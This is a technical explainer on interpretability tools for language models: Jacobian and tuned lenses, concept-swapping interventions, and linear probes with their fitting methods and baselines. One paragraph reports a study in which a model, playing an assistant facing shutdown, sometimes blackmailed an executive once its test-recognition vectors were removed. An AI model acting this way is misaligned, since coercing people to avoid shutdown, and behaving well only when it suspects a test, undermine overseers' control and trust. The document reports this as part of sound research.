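Averaging over texts can cancel effects that depend on context. In the toy MLP with one neuron, the gradient of the pronoun functional is (2, 0) when the first coordinate is below 1 and (−6, 0) when it is above. If three quarters of the texts fall below 1 and a quarter above, the first component of the average gradient is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0. The averaged functional then gives no weight to the first coordinate, even though it affects the pronoun on every text.

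Because the J-lens averages over later positions, its score concerns a token's chances at any point from here on, whereas the functional u_she − u_he on the last vector concerns only the next token. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to come next. The J-lens can detect this because its derivatives include the effect of the vector at "Jordan" on the final vectors at later positions. Nanda notes that J-lens variants restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only mildly in the paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues told him that even these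 variants give visibly better readings in the earlier layers, an improvement the tests capture poorly.

Other choices matter less. The default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the production model used in most of the experiments, stops one layer before the end because the last layer sometimes added noise. Freezing the attention patterns somewhat increased the effect of removing the directions. The J-lens outperformed both other lenses with only ten texts, and using all 1,000 improved it modestly.

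### Reading unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts to compare the lenses. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known intermediate concept that is neither in the input nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step factual questions, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and the overall score summarises the recovery rate over a range of k. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes.

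Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. For example, one factual question has the answer "red" and the unspoken step "Mars". As depth increases, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens's top token is "red" from layer 38 onwards. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers, which is the order the calculation requires.

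Why does a fitted map skip to the answer when an averaged gradient does not? Nanda argues that regression captures everything the model will go on to compute when a concept is present, while a gradient concerns an addition too small to set off that further computation. This can be made concrete with a single coordinate that stands for "France". Suppose it is 2 in one text out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, and a later neuron adds the excess over 1 to the score of "Paris". The neuron contributes 1 on the French text and 0 elsewhere. A least-squares fit gives the coordinate a weight of 0.5 for "Paris". The gradient is 1 on the French text and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.01. The fitted map therefore turns "France" into "Paris" at once, and the averaged gradient leaves it as "France". (The tuned lens minimises a different error, but the same correlation is available to it.)

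The France example depends on the concept being rare. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a Stein-type identity to connect the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout. In the identity's basic form, if the activations follow a normal distribution, the average gradient of a function equals its least-squares slope, however curved the function is. Gradients therefore do better in the France example because the activations are not normally distributed. However, the averaged slope towards "Paris" is too small for the French text itself, where the true slope is a hundred times as large.

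The ranking reverses if the aim is to predict the next token. At every depth, the tuned lens agrees best with the model's final distribution, which it is trained to match, and through most of the network the J-lens agrees least. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's success in early layers depends little on the activation. Its matrix there is close to the identity, and without the constant term its readings were almost the same as those of the logit lens. A good prediction at those depths mostly reflects u_t·b_l, which is the same for every input.

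### Swapping and removing what the lens finds

A correct reading could still come from a direction that later layers ignore. Gurnee and colleagues therefore intervened along the vectors v_t = J_lᵀu_t, using the weights of the functional as directions to add. To exchange "spider" for "ant", they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V, find the coordinates c that best express the activation in terms of them, and swap the two entries:

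c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which accounts for the overlap between the two vectors. For example, let v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 0, 5). The functionals give 3 for "spider" and 1.8 for "ant", but the "ant" reading comes entirely from the overlap, so the coordinates are (3, 0). Swapping them to (0, 3) changes the activation to (1.8, 2.4, 5), and the readings become 1.8 for "spider" and 3 for "ant". The third component of h stays at 5 because its direction is at right angles to both vectors.

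On the spider prompt, this changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the model's top choice became the answer matching the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps succeeded more often with J-lens vectors than with the other lenses' vectors on all three models. On the two-step prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' vectors for it.

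Swapping in the vector for an intermediate concept such as "ant" might work only because that vector contains some of the vector for the answer, "6", so that the intervention inserts the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers' own vectors at different depths. In the median case, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier than the answer swap, which should not happen if it worked through a hidden copy of the answer.

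The same edit can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. But across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. In most failures, the original concept had a low J-lens reading, especially when it was a number word. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that the lens misses.

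In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They took the mean activation over prompts that imply the concept and subtracted the mean over all the concepts. They then split this direction into two parts, a combination of at most 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights and a remainder. The J-lens part typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping along it redirected the answer on 61 per cent of 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60 per cent). Swapping along the remainder redirected the answer on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. Most of the difference between activations with and without the concept therefore had little effect on the answer.

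Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. Doing this over the widest range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. They compare the vectors to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists link to conscious access. How well the lens reads an activation doesn't depend on whether that comparison is right.

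### Missing concepts and unused readings

The J-lens has a functional only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to combine them. More diffuse concepts may not show up at all. The list of tokens also doesn't show how its entries are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a text that mentions a spider and eight legs of lamb.

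Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 J-lens vectors active at a time. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue that the number of distinct contents is probably smaller, because several tokens may describe facets of one thing. A test with lists of words supports this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were among the top 25 tokens at any layer, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. A high reading for "whale" may therefore indicate little more than the category "animals".

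In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network and predictions of the next token in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack the kind of content the lens reads or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to detect it so far from the output. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a variant, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of error in the backward pass and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

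A clear reading of a concept does not show that the model uses it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each in a recognisable language such as Spanish, with four kinds of task. The language's name appeared in the readings about equally often in all four. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue a Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

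An empty J-lens reading is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. To break lines at the right width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 was breaking lines, number words were essentially absent from the J-lens readings, and swapping their vectors did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, number words appeared and the swap changed its answer.

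Nanda expects many false positives and more trouble with interventions than with readings, because adding an imperfect vector also adds its error. He is particularly wary of experiments in which the model writes long responses, such as one where Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that the model's recognition of a test had restrained it. Nanda suggests that the increase may be partly due to the intervention stopping the model from writing those words, since a response that never mentions a test is likely to continue differently. Explicit mentions of a test did fall from 71 to 3 per cent. He still expects some real effect, because before the intervention there was no blackmail even in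 runs that never mentioned a test.

### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts. They had to write new test prompts, partly because the model is weaker than Claude. The results on translation and misspellings held up. They also count word associations as a success despite low scores, because their test accepted only one answer where several were reasonable. Rhymes and arithmetic failed, which they say may be due to their own errors or to the model. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are linearly related. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept may therefore have worked by changing the answer directly, an explanation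 that the timing check counts against in Claude.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the J-lens with the plain logit-lens projection on the open model Minerva-7B by checking whether each ranks the true answer among its top ten tokens. In early layers, only the J-lens did so in six cases and only the projection did so in four, which looks like noise. In the middle layers, the counts were four and zero. In those four cases, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the projection, so the advantage is real but small and depends on the cutoff.

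*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. A constant term that tracks how common each token is (r = 0.656) contributed to both lenses' scores, but removing it did not change the result. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and leave open whether small ones have the same structure. The replications so far suggest checking the J-lens against the logit lens on each new model before relying on it.

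### What else the scores contain

The top of a ranked list shows only a little of what the scores contain. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much more can be extracted in *What do your logits know?*. They showed a picture to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. They then trained probes to predict properties of the picture from the residual stream, from tuned-lens scores and from the final logits.

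The tuned-lens data consisted of two scores per layer, for "yes" and "no". In Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on these scores identified which of eight colours the object was with 62 per cent accuracy. Chance was 12 per cent, and the best layer of the residual stream gave 85 per cent. The final logits of "yes" and "no" gave only 14 per cent, but an equal number of final logits, taken from the highest-scoring tokens, gave 85 per cent. The question often named the colour, which made the task easier, but the probes could also recover properties of the object that the question had not mentioned.

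The scores preserved properties of other objects in the picture less well. A probe that estimated the number of these objects had an average error of 0.60 with the residual stream, 1.13 with the tuned-lens scores, 1.27 with the same number of final logits and 1.78 with "yes" and "no" alone, against a baseline of 2.00. The tuned lens learns to predict the answer, but its scores for "yes" and "no" also vary with the colour of the object and the clutter around it. Two "yes" scores may therefore differ because of something in the picture that is irrelevant to the answer.

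## How is a functional fitted from labelled activations?

Observable propagation and the lenses take their functionals from the model's weights or gradients, and they describe a property through tokens. Some properties have no obvious corresponding tokens, such as whether a person or a machine wrote a text, or whether the model is about to answer a question wrongly. For these, researchers collect activations with known labels and fit a functional, called a probe, that predicts the label. A probe usually consists of a weight vector w and a constant b, and its output for an activation h is w·h + b.

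Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer they fitted a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict what the image showed from the layer's activations h, leaving the network unchanged. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with residual connections, the probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent near the output. No layer can add information about the image to what it receives, so the falling error means that later layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. With two classes, as with two tokens, the classifier reduces to a single functional plus a constant.

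### From examples to a tested probe

The first step is to choose inputs that differ in the property of interest, and the negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses a probe for names of politicians. The probe can succeed by detecting politics in general if the negatives are names of other people, or by detecting names of people if the negatives are random tokens. A better set of negatives would include both other people's names and political text that names nobody.

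The next choice is the token position. Many researchers use the last token, because only its vector can draw on the whole text. Others average over positions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives the formula for the averaged reading of a text with n tokens:

(1/n) Σ_j w·h_j

Because the functional is linear, its average reading over a passage equals its reading on the passage's average activation. Averaging can hide which tokens produce the reading. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a component that responds only to French nouns and one that responds only to French verbs both look like French detectors after averaging.

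The choice of layer matters because the best direction changes with depth. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 models. He divided each network into regions of layers around the depths where a concept's two classes are furthest apart. The directions from one class mean to the other at the first and last layers of the dominant region had an average cosine of only 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97. A functional fitted at one layer may therefore measure something different at another. Directions taken after this rotation did better than directions from the layer of greatest separation in 69 per cent of cases. They did better than directions from control layers at a similar depth in only 53 per cent, which chance can explain, so the benefit seems to come from using later layers in general.

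Most researchers fit a probe at every layer and keep the best. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer using a development set, which is held back from training. Choosing it on the final test data would inflate the score, because the highest score among thirty layers is partly due to chance. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the choice by fixing all settings beforehand and reporting every layer, which required 7,744 fitted classifiers. Its probes for arithmetic carries were most accurate at the end of the prompt and at the digits of the answer. But it found no evidence that a linear probe could reliably read the upcoming result digit, either at the end of the prompt or two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning.

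A negative result like this one does not show whether the information is absent or encoded nonlinearly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) checks this for medical statements by fitting a small network with 128 hidden units at the same layer. If the network does much better than the linear probe, a single direction does not capture the whole signal.

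Before fitting, researchers usually standardise each entry of the activation, because a few entries may vary far more than the rest. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) subtract each entry's mean μ_j and divide by its standard deviation s_j, computing both on the training data only so that the test data don't influence the fit. They then convert the probe fitted to these standardised values into a functional on the residual stream by dividing each weight w_j by s_j and subtracting the sum of w_j μ_j / s_j from the constant. They use 64 per cent of the examples for training, 16 per cent for choosing settings and 20 per cent for testing.

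A random split puts the same sources and sentence patterns in the training and test sets, so the test cannot show whether a probe relies on those patterns. A more informative test uses held-out data of a different kind, such as statements about another subject or prompts in another format.

### What each method optimises

Most linear probes are fitted by one of four methods. Let y_i = ±1 be the label of example i, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the two classes, and let δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

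**Logistic regression** chooses w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels, and the reading w·h + b is the probe's estimate of the log-odds of the positive class. The second term penalises large weights, which is necessary because activations have so many entries. With 500 examples and 4,096 entries, some weighted sum will separate the two classes perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one. Multiplying w and b by ten then makes every prediction more confident and lowers the first term further, so without a penalty there is no best solution and the weights grow without limit. Gao and colleagues pick the λ with the highest accuracy on the validation data, then refit on the training and validation data together. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026)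 fits both logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, whose loss is zero for examples that are on the correct side by at least a set margin.

**Ridge regression** minimises the squared error of the reading plus a penalty:

(1/n) Σ_i (y_i − w·h_i − b)² + α‖w‖²

Ridge regression also suits numerical targets, such as a place's latitude or a logit difference. The solution is w = (S + αI)⁻¹c, where S is the covariance matrix of the activations, α the strength of the penalty on large weights, I the identity matrix and c the vector of covariances between each activation entry and the target. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will succeed, and tries values of α from 10 to 100,000.

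**Difference in means** sets the weight vector w to δ, the difference between the class means, and usually puts the threshold halfway between them. Among weight vectors of a given length, δ puts the two classes' mean scores furthest apart. The method does not take into account how the examples spread around the means, and it does not fit w by minimising classification error.

**Linear discriminant analysis** takes the spread into account. It sets

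w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. This choice maximises (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw), the squared distance between the mean readings divided by the variance of the readings within a class. For vectors with 4,096 entries, however, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, which a few hundred examples cannot determine. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which uses the method to tell human text from machine-written text, therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This mixes the estimated Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, in effect trusting the estimated correlations only in part.

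### An example in which the methods disagree

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the class means are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), and the classes are equally common. Within each class both coordinates follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The difference in means is δ = (1, 0), so that method ignores the second coordinate. Linear discriminant analysis gives

w = Σ⁻¹δ ≈ (2.78, −2.22)

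The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes and, on its own, does not help identify an example's class. It gets a large negative weight because it shares noise with the first. If the second coordinate is high, the first is probably also higher than usual for its class, and the best estimate of the excess is 0.8 times the second coordinate. The discriminant subtracts that estimate, since w·h = 2.78(h₁ − 0.8h₂). Subtracting it reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the distance between the class means at 1, so the discriminant classifies about 80 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 69 per cent for δ.

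Take the activation (0.7, 1.3). The difference in means gives 0.7 and assigns it to the positive class. The discriminant gives 2.78 × 0.7 − 2.22 × 1.3 ≈ −0.94, which means that this activation is about 2.6 times as likely in the negative class. Someone who took the discriminant's weights for a picture of the property would conclude that positive examples have a low second coordinate, and they do not. (Whether one should ever add such weights to an activation is a separate question.)

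With enough data, logistic regression arrives at the same weights as the discriminant in this example. Ridge regression on the labels gives the direction

(1, −0.8/(1 + α))

Without a penalty, this is also the discriminant's direction. At α = 1 the fitted direction is (1, −0.4), with an accuracy of about 76 per cent, and as α grows it approaches the difference in means. A heavy penalty also moves logistic regression towards the difference in means when the classes are balanced. Full shrinkage does the same to the discriminant. The four methods differ mainly in how far they rely on correlations estimated from the training data, which is a risk if those correlations do not hold elsewhere. If the covariance in the example drops to zero on new data, the discriminant's accuracy falls to 65 per cent, while that of δ is still 69 per cent.

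### Comparisons on language models

The gap between the methods ranges from nothing to several percentage points. *AxBench* (2025) scored methods for detecting concepts in text by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Difference in means and a fitted linear probe were among the best three, with no significant difference between them. On the same benchmark, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.946 for both on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with 144 training texts per concept. That is too few texts to estimate well how thousands of entries vary together, which may be why the fitted probe did no better than difference in means.

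Gao and colleagues found a larger gap across six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and six datasets, including sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. At the best layer, average accuracy was 86.6 per cent for logistic regression with a tuned penalty, 83.6 per cent for logistic regression with a fixed penalty and 82.7 per cent for difference in means. The gap may partly come from the threshold, because their difference-in-means classifier puts it halfway between the two means, which works poorly if one class is more spread out than the other. A poorly placed threshold does not affect AUROC.

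The penalty mattered nearly as much as the method. On the CounterFact dataset with the smallest Qwen model, the fixed penalty gave 73.4 per cent, difference in means gave 77.8 per cent, and the tuned penalty gave 80.0 per cent. A comparison that uses a default penalty can therefore put either method ahead.

A more accurate fitting method can give a less stable direction. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples, refitted, and compared the resulting directions. For logistic regression, the median cosine similarity, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. Difference in means was more stable than either on average, as expected, since it estimates only two means. Researchers therefore have reason to prefer tuned logistic regression for classification and some reason to prefer difference in means for interpreting the direction itself.

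### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe gives non-zero weights to at most k entries. Trying every set of k entries is usually too slow, so researchers rank the entries, for example by how much their means differ between the classes, keep the top k and refit. They can also penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* does this on the last token's vectors from all layers at once, then refits a probe on the remaining entries.

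Gurnee and colleagues developed sparse probes for MLP neurons. An individual neuron may well have a meaning of its own, because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Individual entries of the residual stream have no such meaning, so it matters little whether a probe uses only a few of them. Sparsity becomes more meaningful if one first rewrites the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Feature Hedging* (2025) searches these directions for the single one that best detects a concept.

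### How a probe can succeed without revealing much

A probe has parameters of its own, so some of its accuracy may come from what it memorised during fitting. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a real task with a control task. They fitted probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model based on a recurrent network, to predict the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, every "dog" in the corpus counted as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

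A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points of accuracy but gave the probe a far greater capacity to memorise, which is a good argument for linear probes, although 71.2 per cent on the control shows that they memorise too. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because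 the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption behind this method, that random labels guarantee that the representation contributes nothing. The paper's own technique, which extracts labels through prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, the technique must have learned the tags by itself, but other tests in the paper suggested that it learned less by itself than ordinary probes did. The objection is persuasive because the random tag is a function of the word, and the representation contains the word. A high control score may therefore reflect how easily words can be identified from the activations, as well as how much the probe can memorise.

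Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that Alice knows all n labels and wants to send them to Bob, who has only the activations. She sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K classes. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. They refit after each block, and the total is

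t₁ log₂K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

where p_i is the probe fitted on everything up to block i. Take 100 labels with two classes. The first ten cost 10 bits. If the probe fitted on them gives probability 0.9 to each of the other correct labels, those cost about 14 bits, for a total of 24. If it gives only 0.6, they cost about 66 bits and the total is 76. The code is short when a few examples are enough to find the pattern.

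A probe with two hidden layers, trained on ELMo's context-independent word embeddings, scored 93.7 per cent on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on the random tags, so by accuracy the embeddings represent the random tags better. Description length gives the opposite and more sensible ranking, with 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random tags. Voita and Titov also found that this ranking held across ten probe settings, while accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them.

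An untrained network provides another baseline. Alain and Bengio found that the first random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut the error of a linear probe from 8 to 2 per cent. Random layers can make data easier to separate, so a probe's success does not show that the network learned the property in training. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) compares trained representations with each other by applying the same ridge regression to different representations of the same places and people, though it notes that such a comparison cannot separate the effects of training data, architecture and size.

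None of these baselines shows whether a label is confounded with a superficial feature of the examples. If all positive examples are multiple-choice questions and all negative ones are casual messages, a probe that detects the format scores perfectly on the real labels and poorly on random ones, so its selectivity is high. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines this problem in probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B recognises a prompt as a test. When the tests are benchmark questions and the ordinary prompts are casual, probes score nearly 100 per cent through format alone. The paper's remedy is to add tests in a casual format and ordinary requests in a benchmark format, so that format no longer predicts the label.

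A confound that cannot be removed by design can sometimes be held constant. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. To control for this, the paper also fits probes to labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot fully explain their success, but this control does not rule out other confounds.

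### Fitted functionals against weight-derived ones

When a task has a token contrast, one can compare a probe with a functional from the model's weights. Dunefsky and Cohan did this for three tasks on GPT-Neo-1.3B. For each task, they took all the functionals from the same layer: layer 6 at the name for pronouns, layer 15 at the end of the politician's name for parties, and layer 16, averaged over the snippet, for code. The score for pronouns and parties is the squared correlation r² between the reading and the model's logit difference, and the score for code is the AUROC for telling C from Python.

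| Task | Observable propagation | Regression | Difference in means | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She" or "he" (r²) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
| Democrat or Republican (r²) | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.0605 | 60 prompts |
| C or Python (AUROC) | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 0.9052 | 50 snippets |

Regression needed 60 prompts to match the weight-derived functional on pronouns and 50 snippets to match it on code. Observable propagation therefore has a clear advantage when labels are scarce, but the comparison does not show that it would keep this advantage with more data. The paper's table labels the regression as logistic throughout, but the text describes linear regression for pronouns and parties, where the target is a number.

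The weight-derived functional appears to do better than regression on party affiliation, but the two scores come from different data. Dunefsky and Cohan tested the functional on all 80 politicians, but fitted the regression on three quarters of them and tested it on the other 20. With only 20 names, the regression's r² of 0.295 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.63, which includes the functional's 0.427. The very low score for difference in means is also hard to interpret. That method uses the politicians' actual parties, but the score measures agreement with the model's output, which differs from the actual party when the model is wrong or unsure about a politician.

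Sixty labelled prompts are easy to produce for most tasks, so needing less data is a modest reason to derive a functional from the model's weights. A stronger reason is that the derivation identifies a specific path through named attention heads, which researchers can test, whereas a regression gives only the functional's coefficients.

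## Why is a readout not the same thing as a direction to add?

Many researchers add a probe's weights to activations to push a model towards the property that the probe detects. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Bhalla and colleagues did this and also compared probe weights with steering vectors by cosine similarity. Both operations treat a rule for reading activations as a change in an activation. Converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product, and that choice affects what else changes in the model's output.

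### Two spaces of the same size

Activations, and the differences between them, belong to a vector space V. The linear functionals on V form a second space, the dual space V*. The two have the same dimension but, as mentioned earlier, respond differently to a change of coordinates h′ = Ah. A displacement v becomes Av, while a functional w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. The reading stays the same:

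(A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v

The matrix A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate. The displacement v = (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) and the functional w = (2, 0) becomes (1, 0), so the reading w·v is 2 in both cases. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres makes the number for a length a hundred times larger and the price per unit of length a hundred times smaller, so the total cost stays the same.

The cosine similarity between a functional and a displacement can change with the coordinates, even though the reading does not. If v and w are both (1, 1), their cosine is 1 and the reading is 2. After a change of coordinates that makes them (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), the reading is still 2, but the cosine is 0.8.

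Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns w into a displacement and works in every coordinate system is the one that always returns zero. For example, the functional w = (2, 0) depends only on the first coordinate, h₁. Replacing h₂ with h₂ + 5h₁ leaves its weights at (2, 0) but turns the displacement (1, 0) into (1, 5). A rule that uses only w must return the same vector before and after this change, so it can't return (1, 0). It can't return (0, 1) either, because doubling h₂ also leaves w unchanged but turns (0, 1) into (0, 2).

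An inner product supplies the information needed to convert the functional w into a displacement. It can be written as a symmetric, positive definite matrix M, which gives the displacement Mw. Adding the raw weights means choosing M = I, the identity matrix. Because M is positive definite, w·(Mw) is above zero for every nonzero w, so adding Mw raises the reading w·h for any choice of M. This largely explains why adding raw probe weights often works. The choice of M determines which other functionals change in value along with w.

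### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they interpreted classifiers fitted to brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe a surgeon deciding where to cut without damaging a certain brain function. Suppose one recording channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that the second location matters as much as the first.

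Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts the signal from the data. They contrast it with an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Up to scale, the pattern is

a = Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Entry j of Σw is the covariance between channel j and the reading w·h. If the signal has variance 1 and is independent of the heartbeat, the filter (1, −1) gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly leaves out the second channel.

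For linear discriminant analysis, w = Σ⁻¹δ, so multiplying w by Σ returns δ, the difference between the class means. In the earlier example with correlated noise, this turns the discriminant (2.78, −2.22) back into (1, 0). In a similar example by Haufe and colleagues, the optimal filter is proportional to (1, 2), although only the first channel differs between the classes. The filter's reading correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone, and the pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

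The pattern Σw is a valid displacement because it transforms as activations do. Under h′ = Ah, the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and the readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so the new pattern is AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣw. But the pattern includes whatever correlates with a high reading in the data. If the French texts in a sample are disproportionately about men, the pattern for "female" has a component away from French, and adding it to an activation may change the language as well as the gender.

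### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for an inner product that avoids this side effect. They work at the last layer, where the logit of token t is u_t·h, and define a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for male to female. The concept is linear in their sense if u_queen − u_king and u_woman − u_man point in the same direction. That shared direction is a functional on h, and it gives the log-odds within every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. This functional depends only on the word pairs, whereas a probe fitted to text could also pick up the correlation between French and men.

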